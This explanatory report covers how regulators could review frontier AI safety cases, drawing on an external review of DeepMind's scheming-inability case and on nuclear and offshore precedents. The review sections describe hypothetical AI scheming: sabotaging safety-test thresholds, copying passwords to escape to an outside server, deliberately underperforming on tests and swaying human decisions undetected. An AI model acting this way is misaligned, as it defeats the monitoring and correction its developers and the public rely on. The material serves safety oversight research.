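# Who should challenge a frontier AI developer's safety case: designs for regulator review

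## What a safety case is and what a regulator must decide about its review

A safety case explains step by step, and with evidence, why people can use a system safely enough in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system writes the case before a major decision, such as opening a plant or selling a product. Someone else reviews it before the decision-maker says yes or no. Safety cases spread through industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules made a plant safe.

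Researchers, governments and some AI companies now want to use safety cases for frontier AI, meaning AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models. The fear is that a frontier model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, or could act in ways its developer cannot control. In a safety case, the developer would explain why releasing a particular model does not carry an unacceptable risk of this sort. The document may be long and technical, and it comes from a developer that wants approval and knows more about the model than anyone in government. Someone therefore needs to challenge the safety case, and the regulator must decide who should do it.

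### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the main claim, and the scope is the setting and period in which it holds. The paper illustrates these parts with a sketch of a safety case for a general-purpose model that anyone with a free account can use.

| Part | What the developer supplies | In the sketch |
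|---|---|---|
| Claim | The safety objective that the system meets | The chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year |
| Argument | The reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim | The model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below a set of capability "red lines" |
| Evidence | Observable facts that support the argument | Test results, expert advice on where the red lines lie, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of later gains in capability |
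| Stated setting | The system and the way people will use it | A model with a trillion parameters, open to the public through a programming interface, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Period of validity | The conditions under which the case lapses | The developer allows a margin for one year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training, and must write a new case once the model outgrows it |

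This is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to be dangerous. Nobody can directly measure the number in the top-level claim. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that a yearly rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million years of operation without an event. The case therefore depends almost entirely on the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The experts must have set the red lines correctly, and the tests must have revealed everything the model can do. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound.

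A reviewer can use this structure to check whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the large one, and whether the evidence supports each smaller claim. Checking the evidence can mean rerunning some of the developer's tests. A specific reason for doubt at any of these points is called a defeater.

A developer can use an inability argument only until its model can do the dangerous thing. After that, it has to argue that safeguards prevent the harm, that the model reliably refrains from it, or that other AI systems have verified that the model will not cause it. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues judged that no well-established methods could yet support these kinds of argument. Two years later, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The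 developer of a model like that can no longer argue that it is unable to help with cyberattacks, so the safety case has to rest on safeguards and on who gets access.

### Checklists, safety frameworks and the burden of proof

Instead of requiring safety cases, a regulator could write rules that specify which tests to run and which filters to install. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty. But they go out of date and encourage box-ticking (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). A developer could comply with every rule and still release something dangerous that the rule-writers had not thought of. In a safety case, the results of prescribed tests are only evidence, and the developer still has to explain why passing them means that the risk is acceptable.

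That flexibility makes the outcome depend much more on the regulator's judgment, so two similar developers may get different answers, and a weak case may be accepted. Outsiders may also find it hard to check the regulator's work, since cases can be confidential. Buhl and colleagues still conclude that safety cases suit frontier AI, because the technology changes fast, the developers hold most of the expertise, and the few companies involved can afford the expense. They would add fixed rules where a risk is better understood. Schuett and colleagues similarly favor broad principles and close oversight at first, with more rules later. They assume, among other things, that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If regulators turn out to be poor judges of adequacy, a safety case loses much of its advantage over a checklist.

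A safety case also differs from a safety framework, which is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework applies to all of the developer's frontier models, while a safety case concerns one of them. In a safety case, it is not enough for the developer to show that it followed its framework, because the framework might be bad. For example, if the framework requires no extra protection for models that score below some threshold on a hacking test, the developer has to defend that threshold.

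Buhl and colleagues describe the starting assumption of any safety case as being that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not, so the developer carries the burden of proof. For example, if tests of a model's ability to help with biological weapons come back ambiguous, the developer cannot release the model, though it could if the government had to prove the model dangerous. To reject a safety case, the reviewer only has to show that some necessary step in the argument fails, not that the model will cause harm.

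The presumption has force only if someone can refuse a release. Buhl and colleagues also discuss a weaker arrangement, in which developers send safety cases to a regulator that has no power to penalize them or restrict a release. This would still give the regulator practice in reading safety cases. A regulator that has these powers must still decide how convincing a safety case has to be. Experts disagree about how much assurance existing methods give, and a reviewer who insisted on certainty could block every model.

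### Why the case needs an opponent

People who set out to show that something is safe tend to collect reasons why it is. This is confirmation bias, and it can happen without dishonesty. A team that has spent months on a model and designed its tests will struggle to imagine failures those tests do not cover. Buhl and colleagues call the need for a capable review body a core lesson from other industries, because without one, errors and confirmation bias may significantly affect safety cases. Their sources include Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan.

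Financial incentives have the same effect. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. The developer earns the revenue from an early release, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The mismatch is only partial, since lawsuits and a ruined reputation hurt companies too. It is probably worst for the rare and very large harms that frontier safety cases address, because no company could pay for the damage.

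The developer also has more information about its models than a regulator does, and has it earlier. Buhl and colleagues note that some of this is tacit knowledge that is hard to pass on even when the law compels sharing. This is a good reason to make the developer write the case, but also a reason not to trust a review that consists only of reading it, since the developer chose what went into it. Buhl and colleagues would want the review body to have access to the model itself and powers to gather information.

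A reviewer can also write its own structured argument that the system is not safe enough. Buhl and colleagues call this a "risk case", or counter-case, and suggest that a regulator might receive one from a third party alongside the developer's safety case. It is uncertain how much protection any of this gives. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work in the industries that use them. Practitioners mostly think they do, but critics argue that safety cases create a false sense of assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review.

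### The four choices in a review design

A regulator that wants safety cases challenged must decide who challenges them, at which points in a model's life cycle, how long the challengers have, and who resolves any remaining disputes.

The challengers could be the regulator's own staff, who examine the case and advise on the decision. They could be accredited outside assessors, which are private firms licensed by a government, as the FRONTIER Act now before the US Congress proposes. They could be a standing panel of experts appointed for a term to review successive cases. Or the regulator could assemble a new adversarial team for each case, whose only task is to find its flaws. The regulator could also combine these options. Buhl and colleagues suggest that third parties might supply evidence for a case, advise the main reviewer on a single question such as whether a test result holds up,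 or review the whole case.

Review can take place before training begins, before the developer uses the model internally, before public release, or later, when new evidence appears. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start the safety case while they plan a training run and to keep revising it after release, for instance when someone finds a new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards). A review gate is a point the developer may not pass until a review is complete. A gate just before release gives reviewers a finished model to test, but by then the developer has already paid to build the model and will fight harder over a refusal.

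The review clock sets how long the reviewer has, what pauses the count, and what happens when time runs out. If the reviewer has too few staff to finish in time, it in effect approves the model when the rules then allow release, and bans it when they don't.

The reviewer and developer will not resolve every objection between themselves, so an adjudicator has to decide the rest. Sometimes one regulator is both reviewer and adjudicator. That saves time, but the developer then has to argue against an objection before the body that raised it. Buhl and colleagues mention an appeals process and regular audits of the review body as possible checks.

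Six criteria help compare the designs: expertise, independence, speed, consistency, accountability and cost. Expertise covers knowledge of frontier models and of risk assessment, and is of little use without access to the model. Independence means that the reviewer loses nothing by rejecting a case. These two criteria are in tension, and Buhl and colleagues give an example from inside companies: an ethics board is more independent than an internal safety team but may have less time and less hands-on knowledge of the models. Speed is the time from submission to a usable answer. A design is consistent if similar cases get similar answers whoever reviews them. Accountability covers whether outsiders can learn the reasons for a decision, and who answers for it if it was wrong. Publishing review guidance and explaining individual decisions would improve accountability, even where the case itself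 stays secret. Cost includes the developer's and the regulator's expenses, and the demand on a small supply of specialists, whom a public body may have to pay above its usual salaries.

### What the law requires in December 2026

American law on frontier AI mostly requires disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Under California's Senate Bill 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can verify their claims (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Illinois also requires yearly audits of safety practices by an independent third party (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). In September, California passed further laws to create a framework for independent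 verification organizations, which would assess AI models, and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A June 2026 federal executive order provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause that denies any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents (Schuett and colleagues, 2024).

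No US law makes a regulator's acceptance of a safety case a condition of release. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) reports that the Illinois law was signed on July 6 and describes it as forcing companies to prove their systems safe before the public gets them, but a yearly audit of practices is a much weaker requirement. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September doesn't create such a condition either. The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord is nonbinding.

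Practice has been stricter than the law. O'Brien reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, and Anthropic won permission for a limited release of Mythos 5 two weeks after the Commerce Department had effectively banned it. The concern in both cases was cybersecurity. A White House official told CNBC in July that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In October its terms were still unpublished, including which models it covers. Developers therefore face something like a required review, with no public standard for passing it.

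An article on the legal site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory preclearance without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals from early December 2026 that would provide this authority, though Congress has passed neither. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would set government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

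## How a review takes a safety case apart, and what it costs

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. A team of outsiders later spent three months looking for flaws in the argument. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), describes each step of the review and the effort it took, so it is a good example for a regulator planning its own reviews.

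The review team had six members, who each worked on the review about one day a week, or about four person-months in total. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need two abilities to do severe harm. It would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, to get past the people and software monitoring it. It would also need basic situational awareness, which means working out and using details of the setting it runs in. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

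### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, one of the review's authors, had developed with John Rushby. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) explains that the author of a case states in ordinary language why the system is safe, but the reasoning underneath should be deductive wherever possible, so that the main claim must be true if all the smaller claims are. The author must also explain, for each step, why the smaller claims are enough. Author and reviewers search systematically for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, and the case records the answer to each one. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

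*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) divides defeaters into three kinds by what they attack, and the DeepMind review contains examples of each.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example from the DeepMind review |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim, by giving a reason why it may be false | DeepMind claims that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but a single faulty software update has cost billions of dollars |
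| Undermining | Evidence, by giving a reason why it may be unreliable | DeepMind compares the model's scores with those of humans, but it tested very few humans and their results were noisy |
| Undercutting | An inference, by showing that the conclusion may be false even if the premises are true | The model failed the tests mostly on its own, but it might do better with the tools and memory it has in real use |

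The kind of defeater affects what the developer has to do about it. For example, better evidence can deal with an undermining defeater, but more results from the same tests would not help with an undercutting one.

### Fixing the decision and the scope

A reviewer needs to know which decision a safety case supports, because gaps that are acceptable in a research paper can be unacceptable in a case for releasing a model. The reviewers could not tell what this case was for. DeepMind's public documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited it, but DeepMind's safety framework described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting deployment to heading off regulation. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, and much of their criticism depends on that choice.

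The choice seems reasonable, because the argument was already influencing how DeepMind judged a model's risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes using the tests on the company's next model, without explicit criteria for an acceptable result. Outside testers had found this model prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

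Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) goes further and sets a formal threshold for the two abilities. The framework treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says it is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached the threshold for these two abilities.

The scope of the case was also unclear because DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in it. Elsewhere the company had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

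DeepMind also did not explain what it meant by "internal deployment". If only DeepMind's staff use the model, it has far fewer ways to do damage than if all of Google uses it. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome, so a bad change there could affect billions of people. The main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, was also broader than the supporting text, which discussed only harm through scheming.

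DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but did not say what measurable change would end that period sooner. The reviewers thought this was a serious omission. A model is more useful if it can plan and is aware of its surroundings, so DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities that, according to the case, the model lacks.

### Reading alone, then modeling the system

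Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts before any group discussion, which prevents the first confident speaker from setting the agenda. Together, the notes already contained many of the concerns that the team developed over the next six weeks, and the reviewers could see that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more concerns.

At the end, the team reread these notes and found a few significant points it had not followed up. One was that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme, but not whether it was inclined to. DeepMind studies the second question separately, in work such as *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*.

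The reviewers next described the system that the case was about, listing 11 components. When a company uses a language model, other software gives it instructions, stores its memories, connects it to tools and monitors what it does, and people approve its work or shut it down. The reviewers said DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. That is a little too strong, at least for the later tests, which Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 3 Pro with extra software that helped it plan and reflect. But the tests still left out most of the system. A model that seems unaware of its surroundings in a short test might learn about them from its instructions, or from notes saved over many sessions.

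The team then worked out its own paths to severe harm rather than relying on DeepMind's. In one, a misaligned model writes code for the company's safety tests and slightly loosens a scoring threshold. Months later, a more capable model passes a test it should have failed. In another, a safety researcher mistakenly runs an experiment with a privileged account and open internet access, and the model copies passwords and sets itself up on an outside server. The reviewers rated the sabotage path as low to moderate in plausibility and the accident as moderate. These ratings are the team's judgment and aren't based on data about how often such events happen.

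The accident doesn't require the model to have stealth or much situational awareness, so the harm could happen even if all of DeepMind's test results are correct. This is a strong objection to the main claim as DeepMind worded it, but a weaker objection to the argument about scheming, because DeepMind could narrow the claim and leave accidents to another safety case.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety management always begins by scoping the system and identifying its hazards. They criticize frontier AI safety cases for relying on tests of a finished model, when a safe design depends on decisions made throughout development.

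### Checking the inferences

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticized each other's work. Their published list has 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted in its paper. For example, the company had acknowledged that an AI might act too fast for human overseers, and that the model might have deliberately done badly on the tests. But DeepMind had not explained why these doubts were small enough to accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

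Some of the new defeaters concern how DeepMind combined the two abilities. DeepMind reasoned that if a model needs both to cause severe harm, showing that it lacks one is enough. The reviewers replied that a model's surroundings can make up for a missing ability. For example, a model with no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions. They therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both.

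The team put most effort into the premise that a scheming AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need equal skill. The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused great harm without hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

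Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike incident meets the threshold, and it contradicts the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. However, it was an accident at another company, and DeepMind's reasoning was about deliberate sabotage. The incident shows that a disastrous change can get through ordinary checks, but not how easily a saboteur could find and make such a change.

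Even so, the premise needed more support than DeepMind gave it. The company's diagram of the argument cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. Since the developer has the burden of proof, the reviewers did not have to show that the premise was false.

### Weighing the evidence and writing counter-cases

The reviewers also tried to weigh the test results formally. In confirmation theory, evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure is the likelihood ratio:

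P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

Suppose a model with no real-world stealth would fail DeepMind's tests 95% of the time. A model that did have it might still fail 80% of the time if it relied on tools the tests left out. The ratio of these probabilities would be about 1.2, so failing the tests would be very weak evidence that a model lacks stealth. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the reviewers thought any estimates would be too subjective to report. The tests also overlapped, so their ratios can't be multiplied as if the tests were independent.

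The team graded the evidence in words instead. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked situational awareness or stealth in real use. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model would realize that it had to change a configuration file, so the team counted the 11 as only about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support.

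The two reviewers who did this work said it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. They recommended it only if time permits. A regulator could still examine the tests closely, since this revealed how much they overlapped, but skip the formal scoring. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to create an illusion of rigor.

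Finally, the team combined its strongest points into three counter-cases, each a complete argument with its own claims and evidence. The team was trying to show only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

- **The tests cannot show that the abilities are absent.** The model may have underperformed deliberately, and the tests observe what it does in a few tasks, not everything it is able to do.
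- **Human oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumes.** AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and in one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.
- **Testing the product is not enough.** DeepMind gave no assurance about how it controls changes to the model, protects the tests from tampering or stops commercial pressure from overriding safety concerns.

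In the counter-case about testing, the reviewers note that safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can demonstrate this by black-box testing alone. A regulator that applied this standard would have to reject every case that rests only on a model's test results.

Counter-cases also have a mixed reputation. Feakins and colleagues note that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the original proposal was to replace safety cases with risk cases, so the rejection is weaker evidence against using them as a supplement, for instance by having an opposing team write one. The DeepMind reviewers found counter-cases useful for discovering new defeaters and for combining separate doubts into one argument that the developer could answer.

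### What the review cost and what it could not check

The four person-months covered a single round of criticism, without a reply from DeepMind, a second round or any reruns of the tests, so a full review could take much more work. On the other hand, the reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing things that DeepMind could have given them, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how it might cause harm. They wrote that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing documents. A regulator with the power to return an incomplete case could therefore avoid much of this work.

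The reviewers could not settle other questions from outside. They did not know which teams used the model, what it had access to or who could shut it down. They could not check whether DeepMind's monitoring worked, and they had no logs of the model's behavior under it. They could not tell whether DeepMind had an unpublished list of hazards or unpublished targets for reducing risk. They did not think direct access to the model was always necessary, but without it a reviewer would need detailed descriptions of the system, sample logs and examples of failures. Some of this is too sensitive to publish, so they suggested that developers share it with trusted reviewers under controlled access.

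### How far the example generalizes

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. It could fairly object that it had already disclosed half the listed defeaters, and that the reviewers held early research to aviation standards. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. A developer that hid its doubts might have drawn less criticism, so regulators have a reason to give credit for disclosure.

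*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a second trial. A team of four spent 12 weeks assessing whether a fictional robotics company could rely on DeepMind's safety case if it used Gemini 2.5 to write code. The team concluded that it could not, because the case was unsound and assumed oversight inside DeepMind that a customer does not get when it buys the model. Because of that assumption, Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind had written a control case, which relies on safeguards around a model, rather than an inability case. The reviewers had noticed this confusion in their first reading but had not pursued it.

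This trial does not independently confirm the review, because it reused the review's defeaters and shared two of its authors. It does suggest that a systematic search can miss important problems. The team wrote its own safety case for the robotics company and brainstormed defeaters to it. It still left out the risk of an AI influencing employees or helping a malicious person get into the company's systems, and noticed the omission only when it compared the case with government guidance on human insiders.

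The best-supported advice is to define the harm, the system and the setting before examining test results. This matches long-standing practice in safety engineering, and the DeepMind review shows what happens without it. There is much less evidence that Assurance 2.0 is the best way to do the rest of a review. One of its inventors took part in both trials, and many of the main concerns in the DeepMind review came from people simply reading the case on their own. A regulator could test this by giving the same safety case to two similar teams, having only one use the method, and comparing the defeaters they find.

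## Regulator staff as reviewers in nuclear power and offshore oil and gas

Government inspectors in British nuclear power, and in offshore oil and gas in Britain and Australia, can make a company answer their questions. The company may not start its most hazardous activities until the inspectors have examined its safety case and their agency has agreed. The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case could not compel answers or delay a release. The nuclear and offshore agencies have worked this way for decades, so there is a record of what goes well and badly when a regulator's own staff challenge a safety case.

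### How British nuclear inspectors assess a case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses every nuclear power station in Britain, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. Among other things, the operator must show that it has reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law this means taking a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Someone has to judge whether the operator has done enough, because no formula can check this.

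Specialist inspectors at ONR make that judgment. Each works in a field such as structural integrity, fire safety or human factors, and compares the case with ONR's published Safety Assessment Principles. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition, includes the principle that a safety case should identify areas of uncertainty and allow for them with cautious assumptions. Most of the principles are guidance rather than law, so an operator may take another approach if it can show the result is equally safe.

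Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, warns ONR's inspectors against reading a case passively. Before reading much of it, the inspector should work out what a good case for this plant would contain, including the topics it would address and the standards it would meet. Comparing the real case with these expectations makes omissions easier to spot, and Dallas thinks these are often the most serious flaws. The DeepMind reviewers did something similar when they worked out their own paths to severe harm.

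An inspector rarely has time to check everything. Dallas recommends a broad look at the main claims and arguments, followed by close study of the parts that matter most for safety or that involve new or uncertain technology. One technique is the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow topic and follows it down to the underlying evidence. Suppose the operator claims that a cooling pump will start within ten seconds of a power cut. The inspector could trace this claim to a test report, check that the test used the same kind of pump under realistic conditions, and then visit the plant to see whether that pump is installed.

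Sampling works because a weakness found in one place is rarely the only one of its kind. An operator that misreported one pump test has probably been careless with other tests too. When time is short, Dallas wants inspectors to take fewer samples but examine each one just as deeply. They should also choose the samples themselves, so the operator can't steer them toward its best work. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether a company works carefully, but it is much worse at finding a single fatal mistake in otherwise careful work, because the mistake may be in a part nobody looked at.

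Inspectors also have to decide when to accept an engineer's spoken assurance. Dallas lets them do so on side issues if they record who gave it, but the operator has to supply evidence for anything central to the case, even if that means repeating the original analysis.

At the end the inspector writes an assessment report and rates the case green, amber or red. A green rating normally leads to permission, and an amber rating leads ONR to consider withholding it. If the rating is red, ONR withholds permission, and it can order a running plant to shut down. The inspector rates the case as the operator formally submitted it and ignores any improvements that ONR prompted afterward, so an operator can't earn a good rating by submitting a poor case and leaving ONR to find the mistakes.

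### One reactor design from start to finish

A company that wants to build a new type of reactor in Britain can ask for a Generic Design Assessment, in which ONR reviews the design before anyone has chosen a site or operator. The process is voluntary, but the government expects reactor designers to use it. ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) describes the assessment of a Chinese design that its backers hoped to build at Bradwell in Essex. The applicants were two Chinese-owned companies and the French state utility EDF.

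| Step | Dates | What ONR did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January to November 2017 | Explained its requirements and got to know the design, without assessing it |
| 2 | November 2017 to November 2018 | Examined the main safety and security claims |
| 3 | November 2018 to February 2020 | Examined the arguments behind the claims |
| 4 | February 2020 to January 2022 | Examined samples of the evidence and judged whether the design was acceptable |

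Because ONR reviewed the claims and arguments first, it could have stopped a hopeless case before spending two years on the evidence. The applicants submitted more than 3,400 documents in the last step alone. By then ONR had just over 40 specialist inspectors on the project, about one for every 85 documents, which helps explain why they reviewed only a sample.

ONR sent the applicants 1,681 queries asking for clarification or more information. It also made 56 "regulatory observations", each describing a possible shortfall that the applicants had to do new work to resolve. It raised no "regulatory issues", the stronger objection it reserves for shortfalls serious enough to block a design. The applicants answered every query, and the regulators had closed every observation by the end of November 2021. The regulators published each observation with its resolution plan and the letter closing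 it.

The work led to 95 changes to the design. ONR also listed 243 findings that a future operator would have to deal with during detailed design or at a particular site. ONR's Chief Nuclear Inspector, who makes the final decision, accepted the design in February 2022, but this did not give anyone permission to build it.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how good this review was. The ninety-five design changes suggest that the inspectors had influence, but no one knows how many problems they missed. The lack of blocking objections could mean that the design was sound, that the applicants fixed problems early, or that ONR was reluctant to use its strongest tool. Outsiders can read ONR's reports, but not all the material they are based on. When asked for three of the applicants' documents, ONR took the view that it had received them in confidence (*HPR1000 documents*, 2026).

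ONR (2022) put its own costs for assessing the HPR1000 design at £41.9 million, including outside contractors. The applicants, not taxpayers, paid this under a charging agreement with ONR. ONR had spent between £31.0 million and £34.5 million on each of the three designs it completed earlier. The full cost of reviewing the HPR1000 was higher, perhaps much higher, because ONR's figures exclude the costs of the Environment Agency, which assessed the design jointly with ONR, and the applicants' own costs, which ONR does not know.

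About £9.3 million of the spending went on 26 contracts with outside specialists. Although ONR is a large and well-established regulator, it needed them where it had too few staff to meet the timetable or lacked a particular skill or tool. Its inspectors defined and supervised the work, and ONR kept sole responsibility for the decisions.

### What inspectors changed at Hinkley Point

The best example of a flaw found by ONR's staff comes from the EPR, a French design now under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. A reactor has several control systems so that if one fails to shut it down in an emergency, another should. In the original British version of the EPR, all of these systems ran on software, using two technologies that had originally come from the same company. ONR (2024) explains that a single hidden bug could have disabled both at once. Regulators in other countries had reached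 similar views. EDF and its partner Areva responded by adding a backup that does not depend on software.

This is an undercutting defeater, because all the evidence that each system was reliable could have been correct even if the conclusion that they would not fail together was false. A frontier developer could make the same mistake when it uses one AI model to monitor another. If it trained both on similar data, they may share a blind spot.

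The designers proposed 82 changes during the design assessment, some prompted by ONR and others by experience at other EPR plants. Some of the changes were small, such as adding a short length of straight pipe to the cooling circuit, which reduced the number of welds that nobody could fully inspect.

Critics blame ONR for much more than that. In January 2024 the company building Hinkley Point C said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. ONR could not identify most of the 7,000. It thought few concerned both nuclear safety and its own regulation, and that many reflected lessons from other plants or the particular site. The company classed only 7% of the roughly 2,000 changes made during detailed design as significant, some of them because of cost or delay rather than safety.

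ONR was judging its own work when it concluded that the changes were proportionate, so that conclusion deserves some caution. ONR did admit that the changes took more effort than EDF and Areva had estimated, but the company's number does not show that ONR caused the overruns. An AI regulator could avoid some of this argument by keeping a public list of the changes each objection led to, with the developer's estimate of their cost.

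### Hold points

After a design assessment, an operator still needs a site licence, and it needs ONR's formal consent before starting any construction that matters for nuclear safety. Engineers call this kind of review gate a hold point because work has to stop until the regulator agrees. Further hold points usually come before the operator brings nuclear fuel onto the site and before it first starts the reactor.

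The hold points come before decisions that are hard to reverse. ONR's *Safety cases*, its latest guide for inspectors on the subject, gives the example of a building's layout. Before construction begins, ONR needs confidence that the structure will work as intended and that the layout will allow safe operation, because a wall around a reactor is very difficult to move later. Evidence for other claims can come later. At an early design stage the case is largely a statement of intentions and principles, but by the time the plant is operating it should contain fully developed arguments and evidence.

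Once ONR has accepted a design, it concentrates on the site, the operator and anything that has changed. If it started again at each hold point, the operator would have to pay for the same review several times.

### Piper Alpha and offshore acceptance

The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. On the night of July 6, 1988, workers there started a pump, apparently unaware that a maintenance crew had removed one of its safety valves. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, the fire reached pipelines from neighboring platforms, and 167 people died.

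Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. The Department of Energy then regulated offshore safety while also promoting oil and gas production. Cullen concluded that its inspections had been too superficial to be much use in testing how the operator managed safety, even allowing for the fact that inspectors only sampled. ONR's method could have the same weakness, because inspectors who sample a few things learn very little if they look at each one only briefly.

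Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case for each installation, mainly to assure itself that its operations were safe. He also wanted responsibility for offshore safety to move from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. HSE took over in 1991, and the first offshore safety case regulations took effect in 1993.

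Under the current regulations, which date from 2015, nobody may operate an offshore installation in British waters until the "competent authority", made up of HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator, has accepted its safety case. The operator must show that its management system is adequate and that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and controlled them well enough to comply with the law. For a new production platform, the operator first submits a description of the design, early enough to change it in response to comments. HSE charges operators for the time its staff spend on this work.

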